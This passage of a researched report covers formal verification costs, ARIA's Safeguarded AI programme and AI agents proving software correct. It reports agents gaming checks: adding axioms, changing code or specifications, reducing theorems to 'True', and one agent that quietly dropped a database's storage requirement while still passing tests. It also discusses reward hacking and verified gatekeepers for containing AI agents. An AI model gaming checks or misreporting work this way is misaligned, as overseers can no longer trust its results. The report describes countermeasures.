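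The last case took a lot of work because the kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. The kernel creates and deletes reply capabilities during ordinary message handling. Some of the properties the team now needed were false, so they had to rework the invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

However, developers of a verified kernel don't have to fix implementation bugs, which are a common reason for changing code. Before the second stage of the proof began, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

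The first stage also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the prototype. Roughly half fixed mistakes in the design, and the others made the proof easier. Getting the specification right therefore took more work than the four months spent writing it.

### Ten million lines

Verifying seL4's 7,500 lines took 11 person-years, or about 1.5 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 14,700 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide, so the work would have occupied all of them for about three years. The seL4 team put the total cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line, which comes to $3.6 billion for ten million lines.

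A straight-line estimate is probably wrong, because proofs don't grow in proportion to the statements they prove. Matichuk and colleagues compared 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate results of a proof) from seL4 and two other large projects, about 215,000 lines of proof in all. Proof length grew with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long needed a proof about four times as long. Statements also tend to get longer as programs do. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that lines of specification rose with lines of code in seL4.

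Suppose that proving a component of *s* lines costs *c* × *s*², with *c* set so that 7,500 lines cost 11 person-years. A system of *N* lines that splits into *N*/*s* independent components then costs

(*N*/*s*) × *c* × *s*² = *c* × *N* × *s*.

For ten million lines, the total depends on the size of the components:

| Lines in each component | Person-years |
|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (no division) | about 20 million |
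| 75,000 | 147,000 |
| 7,500 | 14,700 |
| 750 | 1,470 |

The straight-line figure is right only if the system splits into about 1,300 parts the size of seL4 and specifying the connections between them takes no effort. This model is rough because it applies a pattern from single lemmas to whole programs, but it shows why the same rate per line can be far too low or far too high.

This estimate is too low for most existing software, whose parts depend on one another in ways that nobody wrote down. The seL4 team also made their job easier by running the kernel on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, which avoided nearly all the difficulty of programs that do several things at once. They could rewrite awkward code to suit the proof. Maintenance would add about 2,500 person-years of proof repairs annually if developers changed 5 per cent of the ten million lines each year and every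 change was as disruptive as adding reply capabilities was to seL4.

The figure is too high for new software that people design with proof in mind. The seL4 team expected a second kernel to need 6 person-years of proof instead of 20, because it already had the tools. Parts of IronFleet also took less work once general tools existed. Its programmers spent a person-month on code to pack and unpack network messages for IronRSL alone, then several more weeks on a general version. After that, adding the part specific to IronRSL took two hours. The seL4 team needed only about seven person-months to prove that their kernel enforces its access controls, because they could reason about the short specification and use the earlier proof to extend the result to the code.

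Weaker properties take even less work to verify. Facebook's Infer can analyse millions of lines a day, but it proves only the absence of certain errors, such as the use of a null pointer. A system also may not need a proof for every line. If a verified kernel can contain failures in the rest of the system, and only 1 per cent of the ten million lines are critical, the straight-line estimate falls to about 150 person-years.

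### What the labour bought

HACMS, a DARPA programme to make vehicle software resistant to hackers, tested that last idea. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as functional correctness plus suitable safety and security properties. The programme worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A team of professional attackers first had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

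Over the next 16 months, researchers rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter ignores any message without proper authentication. The attackers had another six weeks and the complete source code, but failed to break in. At seL4's rate, full proofs for all of the new code would have taken about 117 person-years.

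This first result can't separate the effect of the proofs from the effect of the redesign, because the original quadcopter had almost no security. The second test is better evidence. The researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, with the critical software in one partition and an ordinary Linux system running a camera application in another. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. The attackers then tested the isolation between partitions, which the seL4 team had proved, starting with full administrator access to the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight.

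The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. Verified software is often slower, but the slowdown can be small. Code compiled by CompCert ran 12 per cent slower than code from a standard compiler at a common optimisation setting. The gap was larger for IronRSL, as an unverified rival handled up to 2.4 times as many requests.

Six weeks of failed attacks would prove little without the theorem, and the rules excluded physical access and faulty hardware. Still, HACMS is good evidence that a small verified part can protect a large unverified system. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* calls the approach a "cyber-retrofit", after the way engineers strengthen old buildings against earthquakes. It also says the programme's success led the US Congress to order a defence study of its methods.

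### Bugs in verified systems

A team under the computer scientist John Regehr built Csmith, which generates random C programs to expose faults in compilers. By 2011 it had found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in the part that reads the source code, which Leroy had not verified, and in the description of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no case where the verified middle of the compiler produced wrong code, although every other compiler the team tested had bugs in its middle part. CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified the part that reads the source.

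When the seL4 team set out to prove that one program can't leak information to another, they found many channels through which it could, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The code met its specification, but the specification allowed these channels. The team closed one by changing the scheduler and ruled out others by restricting how users may configure the kernel.

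An assumption about hardware was also false, much like the false axioms in libcrux. On one development board, the processor often received interrupts that the kernel had switched off. This can't happen in the formal model, so a programmer who trusted the model would think the code that handles such interrupts was useless and delete it. The seL4 team noted that a small change would let the model include the fault.

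The original proof also didn't show how soon a call to the kernel would finish, only that it would. Researchers first calculated a worst-case delay of about one second, far too long for a device that has to react quickly. Reducing it took several redesigns, and verifying the new scheduler alone took nine person-months. The researchers could then give a bound of 481 microseconds on the kernel's response to an interrupt. That is about five times the longest delay they measured, 95 microseconds, but short enough for many devices that must respond on time.

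## What is the reply from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and how has it changed?

Most of the systems a guaranteed-safe design would have to model are larger and messier than seL4. Safeguarded AI aims to have AI do most of the modelling and proving without anyone having to trust the AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, backs the programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple set out the plan in the programme's founding thesis in 2024. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part, changed the programme's director and moved its main application from power grids and clinical trials to computer security.

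### From a description to a checked controller

Dalrymple wanted to use advanced AI to build a system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls this system a "gatekeeper". A general-purpose AI helps to build it, and the customer receives a specialised controller with a proof attached.

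Suppose an island runs on wind, two generators and a battery that holds 20 units of energy. The workflow for building a controller has five steps.

1. Engineers describe the grid, and an AI drafts a world model in a formal language, which the engineers correct. In a very simple version, when both generators run, the battery gains one unit in an hour with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses one. A full battery can't gain any more.
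2. The engineers and the AI write the specification together. Starting from ten units, the chance of running empty in the next 1,000 hours (about six weeks) must be at most 1 in 500.
3. The AI searches for a controller and a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small checker accepts or rejects the proof.
5. People audit the assumptions that the proof depends on.

In the third step, the AI might propose running both generators all the time, and give every level of charge a score as its certificate. A battery holding *c* units scores (1/2)ᶜ, so an empty battery scores 1 and a battery with ten units scores 1/1,024. An hour later, the average score is

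2/3 × (1/2)ᶜ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ᶜ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᶜ,

which is the score it started with. If more than one run in 1,024 ended with an empty battery, those runs alone would push the average above its starting value. The AI therefore claims that the chance of ever running empty is at most 1 in 1,024.

The checker tries this sum at each of the twenty levels and rejects the proof, because the sum fails when the battery is full. A full battery can lose a unit but can't gain one, so its average score rises by about 1 in 3 million each hour. The checker sends this counterexample back to the AI, which weakens its claim so that it covers only 1,000 hours. The rises add at most 1,000 in 3 million to the risk, for a total of about 1.3 in 1,000. This is less than 1 in 500, so the checker accepts the new proof.

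Nobody needs to know how the AI thought of the scores. But the checker cannot test the figure of 2/3, which came from the engineers' records. If it fell to 1/2 during a calm spell, the battery would run empty after 310 hours on average, or about 13 days. An expert auditing the model should also object that it treats every hour as independent, when calm hours tend to come one after another.

### Three technical areas

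Dalrymple divided the programme into scaffolding, machine learning and applications. Scaffolding meant a language for world models, specifications and certificates, along with the software to write, store and check them. The machine-learning area would adapt frontier AI to use these tools, and the applications area would try out the resulting gatekeepers in real industries.

For the scaffolding, ARIA funded 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, to define the language. It offered another £14.2 million for the software, according to the funding notice *ARIA* (Innovate UK Business Connect, 2025). ARIA also chose six teams to work on law, governance and public deliberation. One team, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine different people's safety preferences. This matters because someone has to choose a threshold like 1 in 500.

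The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had begun work on applications by April 2025. In the programme's other work on physical systems, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

ARIA planned to give a single non-profit £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to do the machine-learning work. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA required the winner to have world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about the AI served humanity at large. These terms are unusual for a research grant and suggest that ARIA expected the work to produce something dangerous in the wrong hands.

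### What ARIA cancelled, and why

ARIA never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same thing. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, because many of the abilities they would develop were likely to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA did, moving the £18 million into the tools.

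In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. Those projects were meant to show AI companies a safer way to sell access to powerful models. A customer would get a verified grid controller, for example, instead of direct access to the AI that designed it. That approach would have mattered most if companies had kept their riskiest models off the open market. ARIA concluded that the speed of AI progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The first nine teams could finish their projects.

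Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Ammann published a new thesis in May 2026. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme.

| | 2024 plan | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Language and software for modelling and controlling physical systems | The same, extended to software and hardware, with £18m more |
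| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit to adapt frontier AI | Cancelled; teams use general models |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, with £22m for eight projects |
| Wider aim | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand the effects of AI |

The last row shows the largest change. Ammann wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on improving society's resilience.

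### One language for many kinds of system

The island's grid involves elements that mathematicians usually describe in different ways. Voltage follows differential equations, wind is random, software moves in discrete steps, and the controller may be a neural network. Ammann wants a common language for expressing and combining all of these. She argues that adopting an existing formalism would limit the programme to systems that suit that formalism.

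The language must handle infinitely many possible states. The only restriction Ammann accepts is that the set of states be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on eventually cover every number. The language must also handle both known odds and ranges within which nobody can say what is likely, the two kinds of uncertainty in the heater example.

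She is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, can supply the foundation. Electronic circuits, program structures and Petri nets (diagrams of resources moving between stages) all consist of objects connected under specific rules, so a single language might represent them. She compares the ambition to Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL, the standard database language.

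If the language works, engineers could prove things about parts of a system separately, then combine the results. One proof might show that the battery stays charged as long as the generators deliver a certain amount of power, and another that the generators deliver it as long as fuel arrives. Small components are much easier to verify than large ones, as the estimates for ten million lines of code suggested, but only if they are independent. Theorems about when separately proved parts fit together are meant to let engineers divide more systems this way.

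### Storage that admits only proved facts

Proof assistants and their libraries were designed for people, who work slowly and on a few files at a time. Ammann wants storage that thousands of AI agents can use in parallel. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database and merge its results later. The database could reject any new claim without a valid proof.

For example, one agent might lower the battery's chance of gaining a unit from 2/3 to 3/5 after looking at new wind data, while another agent saves the proof that relies on 2/3. Ordinary version-control software compares lines of text, so it could merge both changes without reporting a conflict if they were in different files. A proof-aware database would recheck only the claims that depend on the changed number. At 3/5, the average score rises by a tenth every hour, so the proof fails, and the database would report the step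 that no longer holds. This would help with maintenance like the work that took the seL4 team a person-year when they added reply capabilities.

The database would still accept a valid proof that rests on a false assumption, as happened with the processor axioms in libcrux. Ammann also wants checking to run in parallel, close to the AI that produces the proofs, so that agents don't have to wait for one slow kernel. A faster, parallel checker is likely to be more complicated, and so harder for people to read in full. Proof checkers are among the software she would like teams to verify.

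### Certificates that a network learns

The battery's scores came from a short formula. Nobody is likely to find such a formula for a national grid controlled by a neural network, so Ammann proposes training a second network to produce the scores. The checker can ignore how that network was trained and confirm only that the scores are never negative, that they reach 1 in every unsafe state, and that their average never rises. Mathematicians call a score with this last property a supermartingale. One of ARIA's theory projects, under Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, extends certificates of this kind to more complicated specifications.

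This part of the plan uses computation in a way that Sutton's essay favours, because training does the search and a failed check produces a new training example. But checking can take a lot of computation. The battery has only twenty levels, whereas a grid described by ten quantities, each divided into twenty ranges, has about ten trillion combinations. Checkers can often clear a large region at once and divide it only where the check fails, but how much this helps depends on how smooth the network is. A learned certificate is therefore much more likely to work for a small controller than for a whole country's grid.

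### Tools for auditing

As AI does more of the proving, the errors that survive are increasingly likely to be in the specification and the assumptions, which people have to judge. Ammann wants software that helps a small team understand the work of many more AI agents. It would look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, show where each choice came from, and point reviewers to what matters most. On the island, such a tool might simulate a month of weather and show the engineers that the longest calm spell lasted only a few hours. They would probably notice the problem sooner than if they had read the formula.

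Ammann's approach doesn't require anyone to trust AI blindly, but she writes that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. She therefore intends to keep asking whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Cybersecurity first

Dalrymple had already suggested in November 2025 that a formally verified firewall could be a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires, but many of their connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He gave two reasons for the new direction. He expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as they took on longer and more complex research tasks on their own.

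In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argued that defenders can win at "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. These attacks work by finding an input that makes code do something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that the code behaves as intended on every input would rule them out. The argument doesn't cover phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. By ARIA's estimate, pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost.

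The call offered £20 million. Blue teams build and verify a piece of security-critical software, and an independent red team tries to break it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. Setting new targets often makes sense when nobody knows what AI will be able to prove a few months later.

ARIA expected each blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. A project running from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for eight cycles, so computing could cost up to £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. People wrote the seL4 proof, whereas ARIA is budgeting for machines to do much of the proving.

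ARIA originally planned to fund three to six blue teams and has since announced eight projects sharing £22 million. ARIA describes their targets as ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. A team that began on the planned date of 1 September would have faced the red team only once by early December, which is not enough to judge the method. ARIA still accepts proposals in quarterly batches.

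### Did the bitter lesson help the programme?

ARIA set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for formal modelling and proof, then concluded that general models would soon do this work anyway. Sutton would have predicted this, and it helps the programme's reply to him. If general models learn to write proofs as they get better at everything, the labour that made formal methods expensive gets cheaper without ARIA having to pay for the improvement. But the decision relied on a forecast, so whether it was right depends on the evidence that AI can now write the proofs, specifications and models that ARIA needs.

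The same reasoning could count against the tools. ARIA moved the money from machine learning to a modelling language designed by mathematicians, which is much closer to the hand-built structure that Sutton warns about. Future AI systems might work well in Lean, or design a better language. Ammann's best defence is that people need a language they can read and a checker they can trust, however capable the AI becomes. AlphaZero similarly kept the hand-written rules of chess while it learned everything else. This defence justifies having some formal language, but it doesn't show that ARIA needs a new one.

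Dalrymple hopes that the tools and general models will improve each other. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and AI companies want hard new tasks to train their models on. When a company trains an AI to write code that passes a set of tests, the AI may learn to "reward hack", for example by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. A proof that the code meets its specification must cover every input, so storing answers doesn't work, though an AI might still exploit a careless specification. If companies train on these tools, their next models will be better at using them.

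### Secure software and safe AI

The programme first aimed to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gates. Its main application now is protecting ordinary software from attackers, many of whom will use AI. This change strengthens Zac Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the agenda looks feasible only in closed domains but would matter only if it worked for near-future AI in general. Software security is one of those closed domains. On his argument, better security is welcome but isn't an AI safety agenda, since a dangerous AI running on perfectly verified servers could still give a customer harmful advice.

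Ammann makes the case for formal verification in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models have reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. The same models help attackers and defenders about equally to find bugs, but defenders must also write a fix and install it on systems that can't easily stop running. Each fix removes one vulnerability, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. She compares the task to the work that kept the Y2K bug from causing a disaster in 2000. A more guarded outside assessment, Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, concludes that more advanced AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to formal verification.

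Her argument is good for anyone who expects hacking to be among the main ways AI does harm in the next few years, but it does little for someone who worries mainly about what a very capable AI might invent or persuade people to do. The work on containing AI agents falls between these two concerns. A verified sandbox would be a real safeguard against a misbehaving AI, because it would limit which files and networks an agent could reach whatever its motives. Like the seL4 partition that held the attackers on the quadcopter, though, it would confine the agent without judging whether the messages and plans sent through permitted channels are safe, whereas a gatekeeper in the 2024 sense was supposed to judge the plans too.

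The change also limits what the programme can show about its own method. People could already verify software by hand, so success in cybersecurity would mainly show that AI reduces the work of writing proofs. It would be much weaker evidence that AI can write a trustworthy model of an epidemic or an economy. The programme still includes some modelling, because ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code down to the processor. Processor makers typically describe their instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that appear when two chips behave differently. Turning such a document into a formal model is a modest test of AI-written world models. Ammann still lists physical systems, epidemics and climate as later applications, and she has left open whether to fund another round of such work in 2027, the programme's last year.

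## Is AI cutting the cost of proof?

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work because it expected that general AI models would soon write proofs without its help. Within a year, that had largely happened. During 2026, agents running on commercial models proved theorems about an operating system kernel, a C compiler and the compiled code of more than a hundred open-source libraries. On the largest projects, human labour per line has fallen at least tenfold. Most of the remaining labour goes into deciding what to prove and how to organise the proof.

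### An agent and a checker

An agent is a language model that can run software, read the results and act on them. To prove a program correct, it runs a proof assistant over and over.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The specification requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The agent's code sets a variable *best* to 0, then replaces it with each larger number it finds in the list. The agent proposes the invariant that *best* is never smaller than any number seen so far. The checker accepts this, which proves that no number in the list exceeds the result. But it reports an error on the other requirement, because nothing shows that 0 is in the list.

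The error is a real bug, since the code would return 0 for the list −3, −5. The agent changes the code to start from the first number and adds to the invariant that *best* is always one of the numbers seen. The checker then rejects this because an empty list has no first number. The agent can make the function return "no answer" in that case or add a condition to the theorem that the list isn't empty. The checker will accept either, but the extra condition weakens the guarantee, so someone ought to know about it.

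Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because if a model makes up a step, the proof checker rejects it and the model only has to try again.

### Why a proof is harder to game than a test

The faulty first version of that function would have passed a hundred tests on lists of positive numbers. Real test suites have the same weakness. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed every test. If someone had thought to ask for a proof that stored data survives, the proof would have failed.

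An agent has fewer ways to cheat a proof checker. It can add an axiom, which is a statement the checker accepts without proof, or it can weaken the theorem. Agents did both in 2026. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that, during the verification of a small kernel, one agent got stuck on a bug it hadn't spotted, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past the problem. In *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents translated the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean, and the first draft reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove.

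Added axioms are easy to catch because Rocq and Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Weakened theorems are harder to catch. Wang and colleagues had other agents compare each statement with the original before anyone worked on the proofs. Reviewing and repairing the statements used about 59 per cent of the project's recorded computation.

### A kernel in 102 days

The kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified is xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about as many as the verified part of seL4, but xv6's developers did not design it with proof in mind. The proof covers the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It allows for eight processor cores running at once, interrupts at any moment and sudden power cuts. A theorem about the whole machine builds on this proof: if a user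 types *echo hello world*, the only possible output is *hello world* or one of a short list of error messages.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who had worked on verified file systems before, supplied the plan. Eight cores, a disk and interrupts can act in too many different orders for a proof to check each one. They used concurrent separation logic, in which the proof tracks which code owns which memory. An agent can then reason about one function on one core almost as if nothing else were running.

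People decided most of the ownership rules, and the agents filled in the proofs. Early on, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents would sometimes change the specification to make the proof easier. Putting them in separate files made it clearer what the agents were not supposed to change.

Over 102 days, the researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. Most were requests to finish a particular proof, and the long ones gave design decisions. The agents wrote 1.27 million lines of Rocq. The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and an error in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor.

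Two people working full-time for 102 days would amount to 0.56 person-years. Per line of code, that is about a seventeenth of the effort specific to seL4, or about a thirtieth if you include the 9 person-years that the seL4 team spent on tools. That work probably should count, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their own framework too. AI doesn't account for the whole reduction, though, because the xv6 project could start from a mature separation-logic library and an existing formal model of the processor, neither of which was available to the seL4 team.

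The two theorems also differ. The xv6 proof covers hardware details that the seL4 proof leaves as assumptions, but unlike the seL4 work, it doesn't guarantee that the kernel will ever respond or that one process can't leak data to another.

The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, plus the rent for several cloud machines. The flat subscription price may not reflect the full computing cost. The agents read 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text), nearly all of them repeated text that the provider had already processed and could supply again cheaply. At an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, the repeated text alone would cost about $86,000. At seL4's cost of $362 per line, a verified kernel of this size would have cost $2.4 million.

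The length of a proof no longer determines how much human effort it takes. The xv6 agents produced over 12,000 lines a day, compared with roughly 50 for a person. They wrote about 109 lines of specification and proof for each line of the kernel, while seL4 has 27 lines of proof per line.

### Repairs

Proofs about machine code break easily, because recompiling even a slightly altered program moves instructions and addresses throughout the code. Few people would be willing to repair hundreds of thousands of lines of proof after every compilation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new code added a check and its specification also had to change.

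Even small changes to seL4 had taken days to verify. But most of the xv6 updates were mechanical, and none tested the proof as severely as adding reply capabilities tested seL4's. The closest was probably the update that fixed the error in the processor model, which changed the rules for page tables (the kernel's maps of memory) and took 10.9 hours of agent time.

### A compiler in six weeks

Wang and colleagues had one expert direct AI agents working in parallel to rebuild the verified core of CompCert in Lean. In about six weeks, the agents wrote 392,000 lines of code and proof and discharged all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list. They used at least 83.5 billion tokens, mostly for reading.

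Because the Rocq version existed, the agents knew which definitions and lemmas would lead to the goal. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical content, and only three proposed a technical solution, one of which an agent had to correct. The xv6 researchers, who had no earlier proof to follow, intervened in the design throughout. The most useful finding from comparing the two projects is probably that agents needed very little technical help when somebody had already worked out the structure of the proof.

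The Lean version compiles programs about half as fast as the original, though the compiled programs run at the same speed. Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version while preserving the correctness theorem. Across 29 test programs, code from the improved Lean compiler ran in 11.7 per cent less time than code from the original, and code from the improved Rocq compiler ran in 2.3 per cent less. GCC, a standard unverified compiler, had beaten the original by about 20 per cent, so the agent's day of work on the Lean version closed roughly half the gap. Wang and colleagues ran this model only once in each environment, so Lean's lead over Rocq might not be repeated.

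### Beside the hand-built record

Smaller projects fit the pattern. Slides from Lean's developers (June 2026) describe how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to prove one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq programs, correct by adapting a human-written proof for a related stage.

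| Project | Size of the result | People and time | AI used | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | 1.27 million lines of Rocq | 2 people, 102 days | Claude, running for 2,153 hours | 11 person-years for seL4, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert in Lean | 392,000 lines of Lean | 1 person, 6 weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | 3 person-years for the first version in Rocq |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 lines of Lean | 1 person, 27 working days | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 5 to 6 months (estimate) |
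| CertiCoq stage | 7,800 lines of Rocq | About 96 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Several months for a related 5,300-line proof |

None of the figures in the last column comes from a controlled comparison. The Move figure is a guess about work that nobody did, and the CompCert and CertiCoq agents had human proofs to imitate. Still, the savings range from about fourfold for Move to more than twentyfold for CompCert, which is too much for loose comparisons alone to explain.

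### Proofs for existing libraries

These projects each concentrated on one program. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried to cover many. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, the researchers used the developers' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test shows that the program survived the inputs it tried, while the corresponding theorem is that no input under 64 megabytes can crash it.

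OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines of Rocq, around 600,000 for each compiled program. It says the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

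A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. The guarantees also apply only to 239 entry points in a modelled computer, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out, and they don't cover several threads running at once. But crashes of this kind cause many of the worst security holes, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries first. The security firm Zellic also works on compiled programs. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof about everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

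### Single proofs and whole systems

Benchmark results are less dramatic, partly because benchmarks go out of date. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge et al. asked models to add the missing annotations to more than 750 programs, averaging about 70 lines each, so that an automatic verifier, Dafny, would accept them. The best score was 68 per cent, but the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) drew 849 tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, and their best combination of model and agent completed more than 80 per cent.

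Neither score shows how an agent would do on a whole system. If an agent proved 99 per cent of the 4,908 obligations in CompCert, 49 would remain, probably the hardest, and the final theorem may need all of them. Wang and colleagues had to guide agents through the last obligations in dedicated sessions. Benchmarks also tend to leave out the difficult parts of real software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) observes that earlier Rocq benchmarks consisted almost entirely of programs without concurrency or shared memory.

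Benchmarks are more useful for prices. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports that its proof agent cost an average of $0.36 per proof obligation on one set of C programs and $1.03 on another, and took an average of 165 seconds per obligation. At the higher price, a thousand obligations would cost about $1,000. They would take 46 hours one after another, or less than an hour if a hundred agents worked in parallel.

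Evidence that AI struggles to verify real systems has quickly become outdated. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) called human effort the main obstacle to verifying systems like seL4. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two reasoning models failing on a seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps. The models recognised the project but misused *wp*, a proof command specific to this style of verification. The complete xv6 proof followed in September. It shows that agents can learn the conventions of a large project when people set the project up for them, though not that they can now prove that particular seL4 theorem.

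### Mathematics

The same agents and proof assistants work on mathematics, where the results have come even faster. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Three papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking helped, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

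In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can far outpace classical ones. Its research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

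The statement of the theorem is short. It concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are each +1 or −1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has variance at least ε, then at least one input has influence at least (ε/*d*)ᶜ, where *c* is a constant that is the same for every such polynomial. An input's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that input flips. Lean's mathematical library already defines polynomials and variance, so an expert can check in a few minutes that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

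The xv6 theorem about *echo hello world* also sounds short, but its formal statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a 21,212-line model of the processor. The statement must define the disk, memory, console, every permitted command and every error that may occur. Mathematicians have used the same definition of a polynomial for generations, but nobody had needed an exact account of this machine before. A kernel also changes with each new version, so its proof may need more work, whereas a mathematical theorem stays proved. AI's success in mathematics therefore shows that it can find difficult proofs, but is much weaker evidence about how much work it takes to state what a system should do.

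The Lean code doesn't settle everything even in mathematics. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean, and notes that nobody has yet run them systematically on the OpenAI manuscripts.

### Where agents get lost

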